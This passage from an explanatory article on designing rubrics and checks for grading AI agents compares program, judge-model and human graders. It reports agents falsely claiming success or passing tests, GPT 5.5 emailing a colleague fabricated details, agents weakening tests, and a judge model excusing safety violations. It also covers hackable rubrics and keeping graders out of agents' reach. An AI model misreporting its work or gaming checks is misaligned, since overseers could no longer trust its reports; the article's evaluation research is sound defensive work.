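| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Across all seven, the human rubric gave results 22 to 28 points higher than the model-written one. Having the model write more rubrics, or revise them repeatedly, made little difference. For Gemini 3 Flash, two criteria picked at random from the human rubric gave 75.4%, compared with 58.0% for a complete model-written rubric.

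In one example, a user wants a program that converts every possible SQL query into the query language of another database, MongoDB. This is unrealistic, and the human rubric requires the response to say so and to define which queries it covers. The model instead wrote route checks, in the sense used for the nightly job, requiring a particular software library and a particular way of organising the code, neither of which the user requested. These checks miss the purpose of the request, and the honest response fails this rubric while one that falsely claims to handle every query passes.

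The gap may be smaller in practice. The researchers chose pairs in which the worse response looks better, for instance because it is longer. This is also how a judge can score below 50%. They count a model's criterion as spurious if it matches nothing in the human rubric, which was true of 54% to 76% of criteria, depending on the method. Some of those may be real requirements that the annotators forgot. The benchmark also covers only single responses, and an agent's run contains much more to judge.

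The models in *RubricBench* also had to write their rubrics without looking anything up, whereas the model in *Agentic Rubrics*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could explore the code first. Raghavendra and colleagues call it an "expert agent", although no human expert takes part. It reads the files around a reported fault and writes checks on the scope of the repair, the requirements in the report, cheating (such as weakening a test) and likely errors when the program runs. When it wrote its rubrics without access to the code, the share of tasks solved by the chosen attempts fell by 4.0 percentage points for one coding model and 1.4 for the other.

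Exploring the code makes the checks more specific, but this can penalize correct repairs. One check requires a method named `visit_Compare` in a particular class, though a programmer could well have fixed the fault elsewhere. When the researchers scored repairs made by human programmers, all of which passed the project's tests, the average was 0.82 out of 1. A recurring reason for lost points was that the rubric was too strict about where to make the edit.

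Raghavendra and colleagues also looked at model-written repairs that passed the tests but scored poorly on the rubric. In a sample of 100 tasks, 54% of the failed checks identified a plausible problem, most often a root cause the repair had missed or a rare case it did not handle. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the task. GPT-5 sorted the checks, so these percentages are approximate.

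### What helps a model write better checks

*Veritas* has a model write each check as a program before any attempt at the task exists. The model gets a description of the evidence the program will receive and a set of principles for writing it. For example, the program should check the results that the task requires and leave open how the agent gets them. Where the evidence includes the agent's trajectory, the model can also search a library of 19,603 rules for fields such as finance, law and airline service. Most of the rules come from *PRBench*, a collection of rubrics that human experts wrote.

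The researchers compared the programs' verdicts with those of each benchmark's official tests, after removing official tests that they found to be faulty. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts match and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If a program returned no verdict, they counted it as wrong. Kappa was 0.79 on the successor to tau-bench, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.55 on a set of scientific computing tasks and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, where agents work from a command line.

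The mistakes were mostly false rejections. On Terminal-Bench, the programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct by construction. A model that has to specify a good solution in advance seems to make the same mistake as an engineer who writes down her own habits.

When the researchers removed the writing principles, kappa on the customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25, because the model wrote more checks and they rejected more good work. Removing the library of rules lowered kappa to 0.47. The researchers had used these tasks while designing the system, so both results may overstate the benefit. Still, they suggest that a model drafts much better checks when experts have told it what matters in their field, and that it needs firm instructions not to prescribe the method.

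### What expert time costs and where to spend it

A model-written rubric in *Agentic Rubrics* costs about 25 cents, and applying it to one attempt costs a third of a cent. A *PaperBench* rubric takes several days of an expert's time. The surgical framework allows three to six months for its interviews, although every surgeon who performs the operation can use the result. Rana and Ivanov's practitioners needed only about eight minutes per task, because software generated most of each task.

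Starace and colleagues suggest that models could help experts write rubrics, and Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that people could review the rubrics that models write. The two proposals lead to much the same arrangement. For the nightly job, the engineers would judge a dozen attempts and explain their verdicts, which might take an afternoon. A model would turn their recorded reasons into draft checks and search the code for the names of the tables and files involved. The engineers would then delete any check that would fail a repair they had accepted.

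## Choosing what to check when several routes are good

After judging a dozen attempts, the engineers have a list of candidate requirements, some of which are still one person's habits. They can ask the same questions about each candidate.

1. Would every competent solution satisfy it? If so, keep it.
2. If not, what was the expert's step meant to secure? If she can't name anything, drop the candidate.
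3. Does the end state show whether the agent secured it? If so, check the end state.
4. Was the step meant to give the agent a fact it needed? Write an evidence requirement.
5. Was it meant to prevent some harm? Write a prohibition.
6. If nobody can check any of these reliably, list the methods the experts accept.
7. Would the same steps in a different order cause harm? Only then require an order.

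After rewriting a check, the expert asks the first question again, because the new version can still reject good work. The kinds of check come in this order because the earlier ones usually leave the agent more freedom.

### Conditions that every good solution meets

Let $G$ be the set of all good runs of a task. A check $c$ is a necessary condition if

$$c(t, e) = \text{pass} \quad \text{for every } (t, e) \in G.$$

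A run that fails such a check is certainly bad, but a run that passes may also be bad. Failures are therefore more informative than passes, so a training method can learn from failures alone.

Nobody can list every good run, so the expert looks for a counterexample, a run she would accept even though it fails the check. If she finds even one, she moves on to the next question about the check. She looks first at the attempts she has already accepted, and a colleague with different habits can suggest more.

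Being strict about this matters because false rejections accumulate across checks. If each of eight checks wrongly fails one good run in ten, independently of the others, only $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of good runs pass all eight.

Necessary conditions are easier to find for some tasks than others. For research reports, Anthropic suggests listing the key facts that any good answer must include, and checking that the sources are authoritative and support each claim. For a repair, a condition that seems safe to require can turn out to have an exception.

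### Tasks where the right action is to change nothing

Requiring the agent to change the code can be wrong for a repair task, because some bug reports describe faults that somebody has already fixed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the correct repair before the agent started. They then gave the agent the original bug report. The agent succeeded if it left the program's code unchanged, although it could edit tests, comments and documentation.

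The five models the researchers tested made needless changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks, even under favourable conditions. The agent could run the code, and the latest Git commit was the repair itself. The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. These are the percentages of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
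|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or, if it is gone, change nothing | 80.5 | 88.5 |

Making the agent reproduce the bug first, which many programmers would call good practice, did not help Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone about equally often with the last two sets of instructions (79.5% and 81.0%). Telling the agent that making no change was acceptable did help. These were instructions rather than checks, but a rubric that gives credit for reproducing the bug and for editing the code would probably encourage the same needless edits.

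Telling agents that they may leave the code alone can also lead them to do so when it still needs work. Gloaguen and colleagues also prepared 150 tasks with an incorrect repair already in place. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks when given only the bug report, and in 81.3% when also given the instructions that had worked best before. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3% to 93.6%.

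So whoever writes the checks needs tasks of both kinds. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when it tested web search in its chat product. Testing only questions where the model should search can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic's engineers also included questions the model should answer from memory.

### Checking the end state

When a candidate check fails the first question, the expert explains the purpose of her step. The end state often shows whether the agent achieved that purpose. A check on the end state lets the agent use any method and still works if the log is incomplete.

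*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind for agents that operate a desktop computer through the screen and the command line. Some checks name an application or a sequence of menus, but the judge model is instructed to pass them if the agent reached the same end state by other means, such as reading the underlying data or writing a file with a program. The trajectory must show that the agent reached that state. The check fails if the only evidence is a claim in the agent's final message, or if the agent reached the right state and later overwrote it with wrong data.

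The rule about claims is necessary because agents falsely report success. In one of the runs, the model Kimi-K3 had to place a user's usual food order. It failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on, and reported at step 43 that it had finished. *AgentLens* (2026), which describes a method for reviewing coding agents' trajectories, cites cases where agents claimed in their final reports that the tests were passing when the log showed failed checks.

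Accepting other routes can change scores a great deal. GPT 5.5's official score on an existing benchmark of desktop tasks was 45.1%. When Hu and colleagues had a judge read the terminal output and tool results as well as the screenshots, the score was 85.0%. Their figure counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which probably explains some of the rise. But an agent that works from the command line produces few screenshots, so a judge that relies on them will miss much of its work.

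The end state has to include everything the user needed. In another of their tasks, an agent had to create five events in a shared web calendar and invite people to them. It created all five in the computer's own calendar application, where nobody else could see them, and invited no one. This run would pass a check that only required five events to exist. If a check names an application, the expert should identify what that application provides (here, shared events and invitations) and include that in the check. Writing directly to a database is similarly risky because it may skip a stock check or a confirmation email that the application would have triggered.

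Some purposes don't show in the end state at all, as with the identity check before a refund.

### Requiring evidence

An evidence requirement suits a step whose purpose is to find something out. Hu and colleagues describe a run in which GPT 5.5 had to open a project document, summarise it and email a colleague for approval. It never opened the document, and instead emailed the colleague a work plan, a list of collaborators and a deadline of 26 June, all invented. Someone could discover this by comparing the email with the document, but only after the colleague had received it. A check that the agent had read the document before sending the email could have stopped it, while still letting the agent use any program to read the file.

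The study of already-fixed bugs gives some idea of how much better this works than a route check. Gloaguen and colleagues had a judge model label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run where it received only the bug report. If each behaviour were used as a check, it would produce the following errors.

| Possible check | Correct runs it would fail | Faulty runs it would pass |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked at the Git history | 36% | 31% |
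| The agent reproduced the bug before editing | 51% | 30% |
| The agent recognised that the bug was already fixed | 9% | 26% |

Looking at the history and trying to reproduce the bug are both sensible, and both were more common in the correct runs. They would be poor requirements, though, because an agent that does one has less need of the other. The last check makes far fewer false rejections. It is close to an evidence requirement, but the judge checked whether the agent said that the bug was fixed, which an agent could say without good grounds. The judge's labels were also imperfect. On 50 runs that people had labelled too, 80.5% of the behaviours the judge reported were correct, and it found 75.0% of the behaviours that people had found.

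About a quarter of the faulty runs would pass even this check, because the agent recognised that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway. An evidence requirement must therefore be paired with a check of the result, in this case that the program's code is unchanged.

The main difficulty is deciding when an agent has established a fact. *From Evidence to Action* describes an audit that found an evaluator rejecting valid runs because the agent had gathered the right facts in unusual ways. A log can also show that the agent received a fact without showing that it used it. For example, an agent might run a profiler to see where the time is going, then ignore the output. The expert can address this by requiring the agent's change to fit the evidence.

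### Prohibiting harm

Experts take many steps out of caution, usually to prevent some specific damage. A check that prohibits that damage leaves the agent free to choose its method and can block a violation during the run.

A prohibition should describe the harm to avoid, not a command that might cause it. "The agent did not delete any rows" rejects an agent that cleans up its own test data and accepts one that overwrites every sale with zero. "The sales records are unchanged" accepts the first agent and rejects the second. Even a carefully worded prohibition can block work the user wants. Yu found that rules against unauthorised changes flagged changes that users had asked for.

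Prohibitions also have two weaknesses that better wording can't fix. An agent that does nothing satisfies all of them, so they can't be the whole rubric. Experts also forbid only the harms they think of. For the kettle refund, the expert could catch unforeseen changes by comparing the database before and after and allowing only the expected differences. That is much harder for the slow job, because the cause could be in many places and a good repair might change any of them.

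### Listing acceptable methods

Sometimes the purpose is clear, but no test of a single run can show whether the agent achieved it. A program that stores passwords should keep them safe even if an attacker steals the database. Nobody can verify that by logging in a few times, so a security expert may list the methods she accepts for scrambling passwords, such as bcrypt, scrypt and Argon2.

A list like this is easy to apply and easy for experts to agree on. But a good method fails if it isn't on the list, and making the list longer only partly helps.

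Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens* (a separate project from the review method of the same name), built lists of acceptable routes automatically. For each of 47 software repairs, they merged runs that had passed the tests into a branching diagram in which every path is a known way to solve the task, treating equivalent commands as the same step. They then scored other runs on how much of the diagram they covered, in what order, and whether they explored, edited and tested in a sensible sequence.

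Of 1,136 runs that passed the tests, 122 (10.7%) scored so low that the researchers call them "lucky passes". Automatic rules sorted these by cause. In 42, the agent had reached a working repair through repeated trial and error, and in 41 the repair was incomplete but the tests had missed the gap. Both are useful to find, but another 15, about one in eight of the flagged runs, were flagged for taking a valid approach that differed from the reference.

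The researchers note that merging fewer runs makes this worse, while merging more makes the diagram more permissive. They merged five, and 13 of their original 60 tasks had too few passing runs to build a diagram. Similarity to known routes also predicted success only modestly. Coverage of the diagram had an AUROC of 0.718 for telling passing runs from failing ones, and the combined score reached 0.766.

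A simple precaution is to return "cannot tell" when a run matches nothing on the list. A person then reviews the run and, if the method is sound, adds it to the list.

### Requiring an order

The order of steps matters when a different order would do harm. For example, an agent must back up data before deleting it, because a later backup would not contain the deleted data. The expert can imagine the steps swapped and ask whether any harm would follow, which shows whether a proposed order is necessary or only a habit.

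Even when the order of steps matters, a check should require no more than necessary. "The agent ran the backup command before it deleted the rows" rejects an agent that found an automatic backup from an hour earlier and confirmed that it contained those rows. A better check is "Before deleting the rows, the agent confirmed that someone could restore them." This keeps the necessary order and lets the agent choose how to meet the requirement.

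Route checks have practical advantages, since a program can often evaluate them directly from the log and they give a verdict early in the run. But their number tends to grow, because an expert can turn any tool they expect the agent to use into a check. Anthropic gives an invented example of a security repair in which the agent must call the tools for reading files, editing files and running tests. An agent that edited the file with a shell command could fix the fault and still fail the check. Anthropic explains that the example is meant to show every type of check, and that real coding evaluations typically rely on tests of the code and a rubric for its quality.

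Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide for developers, likewise advises against rigid sequences of tools on complex tasks. It suggests having a judge model assess whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

### Route checks as guidance in training

Developers who train agents have a reason to use more route checks than this. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, argue that test results alone give a coding agent too little to learn from. A run may last for hundreds of steps and then produce a single pass or fail. If every attempt at a task fails, the agent learns nothing about which came closest. If several pass, a direct repair gets the same reward as an attempt that searched aimlessly through the code and repeatedly ran the same tests. The tests may also be wrong, as they often are in coding benchmarks.

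Their remedy is a rubric for each task that covers which files and functions the agent should work on, what kind of edit it should make, whether it finds the fault, edits and then verifies, and whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps. A language model, MiniMax 2.5, wrote the rubrics used to train the system, so no expert's judgement went into them directly. A second model gives each finished run a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for how well it satisfies its rubric, and the reward is

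$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the run fails the tests,} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if it passes them,} \end{cases} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$, for example, a failing run earns at most 0.4 and a passing run at least 0.6. A run that follows the expected route but fails therefore can't outrank an unusual run that passes. The rubric score only affects how runs rank within the passing group and within the failing group.

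Han and colleagues trained each of two models twice from the same starting point, once with this reward and once with test results alone. On SWE-bench Verified, the rubric raised the share of tasks solved from 36.2% to 38.9% for the smaller model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for the larger, and both used about 10% fewer tokens per task. The gains are 12 to 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so chance may account for some of them. The drop in tokens is expected, because the rubric penalises long runs.

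They also used the rubric while the agent was working. At each step the agent proposed several actions, and the scoring model chose the most promising one. The larger model solved 71.2% of the tasks this way, taking 37 minutes per task, compared with 69.9% and 64 minutes per task when it made several complete attempts in parallel.

These results show that guidance about the route can help, but the researchers tested the rubric only as a whole, so we don't know which part helped. The expected edit location might have contributed a lot or nothing. It is also a fairer requirement in their setting than in most, because they made their training tasks by inserting bugs into working code and knew where each bug was. The engineers with the slow job don't know where their problem is.

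The reward can still discourage a good method. Suppose four runs pass the tests, and three follow the expected route and receive a reward of 1.0. The fourth makes an equally good repair elsewhere, scores 0.5 on the rubric and receives 0.8. This training method compares each run with its group's average, so it makes the agent less likely to repeat the fourth run. The effect would be worse if the rubric could fail the run outright, so it is safer to use a route check to rank runs than to reject them.

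### The slow data job

The engineer's first rubric for the nightly job might contain eight checks, all taken from how she works. The table gives a revised version of each. In this example, the job starts at three in the morning, the store managers need their figures by seven, and the agent hands over its repair as a proposed change for staff to install.

| Draft check | Revised check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
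| The agent ran a profiler before it changed any code | For each change it handed over, the agent had evidence that the change would remove part of the delay (evidence requirement) | Query plans, timing logs and past versions can reveal the cause too |
| The agent worked on a copy of the database | The agent changed nothing in the live database (prohibition) | The copy protects tables that people are using, and looking up a query plan does them no harm |
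| The agent edited only the script that builds the sales table | No other job produces different results (prohibition) | The cause may be elsewhere, and she was worried about side effects |
| The agent added an index to the sales table | Recording a sale at the tills stays within the shops' usual time limit (prohibition) | An index is one remedy of several, and its cost falls on the tills |
| The agent timed the repaired job three times | In a test on a full day's sales, the tables for the morning reports are ready within two hours, and the rest by noon (end state) | She repeats timings in case one is a fluke, and whoever runs the checks can do that |
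| The job finishes in 40 minutes | Covered by the two-hour limit | Forty minutes is only what the job used to take, and two hours leaves time to run it again before seven |
| The new tables have as many rows as the old ones | Every table still exists with the same contents, apart from rounding differences that the finance team accepts (end state) | The row counts also match when the sales tax is wrong |
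| The closing message names the cause and says the tables match | Tool results in the log support what the closing message says about the cause and the tables (trajectory) | An agent can write that sentence without checking anything |
| None | No copy of customer data remains outside the database (prohibition) | Only one of the four engineers noticed this problem |

Some of the draft checks reject good work, and others accept bad work. The index check would fail the date-condition repair that the engineer had already accepted. The row count would pass the attempt that undid a sales tax correction. The revised list still has eight checks, but none of them mentions a tool or a remedy.

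The first check, "ran a profiler", needed two revisions. The first revision took the engineer's own explanation of her verdicts: "knew where the time was going before it changed the code". That wording would fail an agent that read the recent edits, suspected the date condition, restored the old version on a copy of the database and timed the result. The engineer says she would accept this experiment, which is sound even though it changes the code before the agent knows the cause. She objects to an agent handing over a guess, so the check should require the agent to know where the time was going before it hands over its repair.

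Under the final wording, an agent also fails if it makes five changes at once, finds that the job is faster and submits all five, because the overall speedup doesn't show that each change helped. The agent that ran the profiler, ignored the output and rewrote the wrong function fails too, because it has no evidence for its change.

She may not want this check to count in every use. She said earlier that she would accept a lucky repair but would not trust the agent with the next one. If the shop is only deciding whether to install tonight's repair, the checks on speed, contents and side effects matter most. If it is training the agent or deciding how closely to supervise it, the evidence matters too.

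The list also assumes that the job needs a repair. If the real cause is a failing network drive, the agent should report the drive, show its evidence and leave the code alone, but that run would fail the two-hour limit. The engineer therefore needs to allow a second acceptable ending, in which the agent changes nothing and the log supports its explanation. To stop the agent from using this as an excuse to do nothing, she should test the agent on some slow jobs where the drive is at fault and others where the code is.

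## Wording a check and choosing who applies it

The engineer's eight revised checks describe what a good repair must achieve. The program or judge model that applies them has only her wording to show what she meant, so small faults in the wording can cause wrong verdicts. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of their judging system, Sauron, with human verdicts on 2,586 checks of a personal assistant's work. The verdicts differed on 65 checks, and 62 of these disagreements were about how to interpret the check rather than what the agent had done. In 48 of the 65, Sauron applied the check more strictly than the people did, often failing a run over the check's literal wording or a single clause.

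### Four rules for wording

Mehta and colleagues recommend testing the smallest meaningful unit, following the user's intent, and putting the answer in the check. The table applies this advice to the refund and the nightly job, and adds a rule about naming the evidence.

| Rule | Bad wording | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|
| Test the smallest meaningful unit | Three checks: "The refund has an amount", "The amount is in dollars", "The amount equals the price paid" | "The order has exactly one refund, equal to the price paid" |
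| Follow the user's intent | "The job takes less time than before" | "The tables for the morning reports are ready within two hours, and the rest by noon" |
| Include the answer | "The closing message names the right cause" | "The closing message blames the edited date condition, or explains that the database now reads the whole sales table" |
| Name the evidence | "The agent confirmed that the tables match" | "A comparison run after the agent has finished finds no differences between the old and new tables, apart from rounding that the finance team accepts" |

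Experts are usually advised to make every check test one thing, but Mehta and colleagues warn that taking this literally makes the score less informative. They aim instead for what they call "maximum viable atomicity". An agent that refunds $600 for the kettle would pass two of the three bad checks, so it would get two thirds of the credit despite making a serious error. A check can also be too large. If it requires both the right refund and a clear confirmation email, a failure doesn't show which one went wrong. The expert can ask whether she would give any credit for passing a check alone, and make it part of a larger check if she wouldn't.

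To explain the rule about intent, Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A check that took the request literally would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Their check writers therefore read several responses, restate what the user wants and why, and base the checks on that restatement. For the nightly job, a literal check would pass the agent that saved an hour by no longer building one of the tables.

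When the check includes the answer, a judge model only has to compare the agent's answer with it, not recall a fact or solve the problem. The expert can write such a check only for a task whose answer she knows, such as a past slowdown that her team has repaired. She also has to allow for other ways of stating the answer. For example, one agent might report that the database reads the whole sales table, and another might name the date condition. Both have found the same fault, but the judge would reject the first agent's answer if the check mentioned only the condition.

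Ordinary words can cause trouble too. One of Surge AI's checks required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge model objected to "his heart". The repaired check defines alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. (Surge AI finds such problems by trying out each check on a judge model before using it.)

Prohibitions need similarly careful wording. In 14 of the 48 strict readings, Sauron counted an action as breaking a prohibition but the people did not. The nightly job's ban on copies of customer data could cause the same disagreement if an error message in a log file contained one customer's name. The engineer can prevent this by stating what counts as a copy.

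### Common faults in rubrics

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults in rubrics. Three experts criticised 85 rubrics from five collections, some written by people and some by language models, and revised their list of faults until they found nothing new to add. They then labelled rubrics independently. The table shows how often pairs of experts agreed, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

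| Group | Fault | What is wrong with the rubric | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | It uses words such as "good" without an objective standard | 86.7% | 0.59 |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | It bundles requirements together, so nobody can give partial credit | 86.7% | 0.54 |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | It requires a fact to be right without supplying the answer or its limits | 86.7% | 0.73 |
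| Content | Misaligned or rigid | It tests the wrong goal, or is stricter than necessary | 80.0% | 0.57 |
| Content | Missing criteria | It omits something the work should do | 86.7% | 0.69 |
| Consequences | Hackable | An agent can easily get a top score without doing better work | 93.3% | 0.74 |
| Consequences | Low signal | It gives similar scores to work of very different quality | 93.3% | 0.86 |
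| Consequences | Redundant criteria | It counts the same requirement more than once | 86.7% | 0.70 |

The averages are 87% and 0.64. Agreement was lowest for "misaligned or rigid", because the experts had different ideas of how strict is too strict. The profiler check has this fault, so a colleague who only reads the engineer's rubric may miss it. The colleague can judge the check more reliably by looking for a good run that it would fail.

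Qi and colleagues found this fault in 63.2% of human-written rubrics and 20.0% of model-written ones. The model-written rubrics were more often subjective (86.7%, compared with 52.6%) and non-atomic (60.0%, compared with 26.3%). However, the percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, and the two groups came from different collections. In RubricBench, models rather than people demanded a particular software library, so which of them writes more rigid rubrics probably depends on the task.

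The researchers also had GPT-5.2 look for the faults, and measured its success with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the reported faults that are real and $R$ is the share of the real faults that it reports. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 for subjective wording and 0.75 for misaligned or rigid rubrics, but zero for hackable ones. A person still needs to think about how an agent could pass without doing the work.

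### Evidence the agent cannot alter

A well-worded check can still fail if its evidence comes from the agent. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a credit-handling agent whose rules forbid it to set the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program could easily read that field, but the agent fills it in, so its value doesn't prove that the customer consented. The check should look for consent in something the agent cannot write, such as the customer's messages.

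In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to a benchmark of 300 tasks with 2,159 checks. They keep three records of each run: the agent's tool calls, the requests that each simulated service received, and a snapshot of the files and other results after the agent stops. They store the record of tool calls outside the agent's workspace. They add grading programs and reference answers to the workspace only after the run ends, so the agent can't read or tamper with them.

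Several records are useful because one can look fine when another shows a failure. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in recorded runs and paired each faulty run with a clean version, for 637 pairs. In some of the faulty runs, the agent's attempt to save something had silently failed, so the log showed the action but the end state had not changed. Sauron flagged all of these faulty runs and none of their clean versions. Two other judging systems, even with the full log, flagged the clean versions more often than the faulty ones.

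Sauron searches both the log and the end state, and makes specific claims such as "the saved report gives the total as $1,147". A separate step looks up the cited source and rejects any claim that the source doesn't support. Each verdict comes with a list of the claims behind it, so a person can see why a run failed. Sauron caught 97% of planted faults across all types and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Given the full log, the other two systems caught 74% and 84% of the faults, and raised false alarms on 7% and 13% of the clean runs, respectively.

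### Conditions a program can check

A program applies a rule the same way every time and costs almost nothing to run. In *Claw-Eval*, programs check objective conditions such as the contents of a file, the details of a tool call and whether the agent took a forbidden action. A judge model assesses open-ended matters such as the quality of a text or the look of a web page. Forbidden actions include emailing an unauthorised recipient and closing a support ticket before solving the problem, and a single one sets the score for the whole run to zero.

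Ye and colleagues tested whether a judge model could replace the grading programs. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the programs' source code and the full conversation, including every tool call. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the programs had found, and 15 of the 118 failures to recover from tool errors. With the services' logs added, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. The judge had the rule and the evidence but did not apply the rule reliably, and its output sometimes excused the agent's behavior. The sample of violations is small, and the programs determined what counted as one, although a blinded human review supported the result.

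So a program should apply a check whenever it can, but someone has to decide when it can. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but somebody has to judge whether a conflict is material. Rhodes warns that if a program handles the whole rule, it may approve disclosures that nobody has assessed, and if a judge model handles all of it, the firm pays for a model to compare two dates. The expert can avoid both mistakes by splitting the rule between the program and the model.

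Rhodes asked four language models to decide whether a program or a judge should apply each of 73 conditions from the credit agent's rules. Twenty-four of the conditions needed judgement, and each model wrongly assigned between 7 and 17 of these (29% to 71%) to a program. GPT-4o made the most such mistakes. On financial and AI regulations, it made the opposite mistake, assigning a judge to 74% of the conditions that a program could settle. The credit agent's rules refer to database fields, which may have misled the models by making the rules sound mechanical.

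Having the models vote helped only a little. When all four agreed that a program could settle a condition, they were right 83% of the time, but 67% of all the conditions were suitable for a program. Rhodes then tried writing a program for each condition and testing it. To pass, the program had to use only fields that the agent can't write, change its verdict when the relevant facts changed, and keep its verdict when only the phrasing of the record changed. Of the 20 conditions whose programs passed, 17 (85%) were suitable for a program. This was barely more accurate than the unanimous vote and covered half as many conditions.

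These results come from one agent's rules. Under the rule-set, 20 of the 24 judgement conditions needed both a program and a judge, so a count that excluded them would leave only four. The models are also old, but a newer reasoning model did worse, wrongly assigning 92% of the 24 to a program. The sample is too small to rank models, but these errors are a good reason for the expert to decide with a programmer which checks a program can apply.

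Her answer will depend on the field. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 713 checks for 87 tasks and choose how to apply each one. The model matched 82.3% of them to an existing test program, marked 14.9% as suitable for a new program, and left 2.8% for a judge. Existing tests cover so many of the checks because the tasks came with tests. Rhodes's results suggest that the model may have left too few checks for the judge.

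For the nightly job, a program can time the tables, compare their contents, measure the delay at the tills and look for changes in the live database. It takes judgement to decide whether the agent had evidence for each change and whether the log supports the agent's closing message.

### Judge models that open the files

The most detailed study of judge models in this role is *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). It covers 24 tasks in which an agent produced spreadsheets, presentations and other files for investment bankers. Two bankers independently decided whether the agent had met each of 2,464 checks. They agreed on 92.1% of them (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

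The researchers then built a judge, Gandalf, on three principles:

- The judge chooses which files to open and which tests to run for each check, because no fixed procedure suits them all.
- It works in the agent's own environment, with the same files and software. If someone converts a spreadsheet to text, a total that the agent typed in looks the same as one that a formula calculates. Gandalf starts only after the agent has finished, and it can't change the agent's work.
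- It can receive written guidance on the conventions of the field, such as accountants' rules for plus and minus signs.

The main measure was F1 for finding the checks that the agent had not met. With Gemini 3 Flash as the model, Gandalf scored 0.864 and cost $9.81 for all 24 tasks. The best competing system, which works from extracted text, scored 0.852 and cost $46.73. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf's lead was much larger (0.892 to 0.765). On a second set of tasks, such as managing schedules and sending messages, Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% of checks and the text-based system on 21.8%. A cheaper judge that read only the trajectory did nearly as well as Gandalf on these tasks and was wrong on 7.6%.

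These comparisons don't show which principle matters most. F1 hardly changed when Dücker and colleagues removed the guidance, the judge's access to the agent's financial data tools, or both (0.873 to 0.881 across the four combinations). They suggest that the agent had already saved most of the data it looked up, and that many checks contained the expected value, for example "within ±5% of $102.1bn". If so, the checks already contained much of what the judge would have needed from the guidance. RewardKit, another tool that opens the files in place, was about as accurate as Gandalf and cost 24% to 44% less, so Gandalf's access to the files probably matters more than the rest of its design.

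Sanayei and colleagues report that Sauron did better still on their personal-assistant tasks, with an F1 of 0.96 to Gandalf's 0.92 and a 23% lower cost. But Gandalf could not read the agent's log in that comparison. In a separate test, Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 when it lost access to the log, and by only 0.03 when the researchers removed the step that verifies its claims. (They work at Scale AI and drew the tasks from an internal collection.)

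### Comparing the errors and costs

Human experts make mistakes too. The two bankers disagreed on 7.9% of the checks. If every check has one right verdict, one of them was wrong whenever they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least about 4%. Gandalf, with Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong on 9.2%.

| Who applies the check | Typical errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Rejects good work in a form its author did not expect, and passes bad work that fits the rule | Time to write and test it, then almost nothing per run |
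| Judge model | In the banking study, failed 7% of the checks the agent had met and passed 14% of those it had not | About 0.4 cents per check in the banking study, and 11.5 cents for Sauron with a more expensive model |
| Human expert | Two bankers disagreed on 7.9% of checks | At one minute per check, 2,464 checks would take 41 hours |

A judge model's accuracy depends on the kind of check. Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of checks that compared a stated value with the agent's work, but on about 16% of checks of visual style and 15% of checks that traced a figure from one file to another. An expert with only a few hours should spend them on the last two kinds.

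Two judge models with similar F1 scores can also make different kinds of mistakes. When Dücker and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol in Gandalf, F1 did not clearly change, but Gandalf made 92 fewer false acceptances and 155 more false rejections each time it graded the 24 tasks. The more lenient model, Gemini 3 Flash, may be better for choosing among attempts at the nightly job, where good repairs can look unfamiliar. GPT-6.1-Sol is stricter, which makes it a better choice for a check on leaked customer data.

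### When the verdict should be "cannot tell"

Qin and colleagues let their judge model answer yes, no or "abstain", and told it to count only the tool results and file contents shown in the log, not the agent's claims. They leave abstentions out of the score and report separately how many checks the judge could decide:

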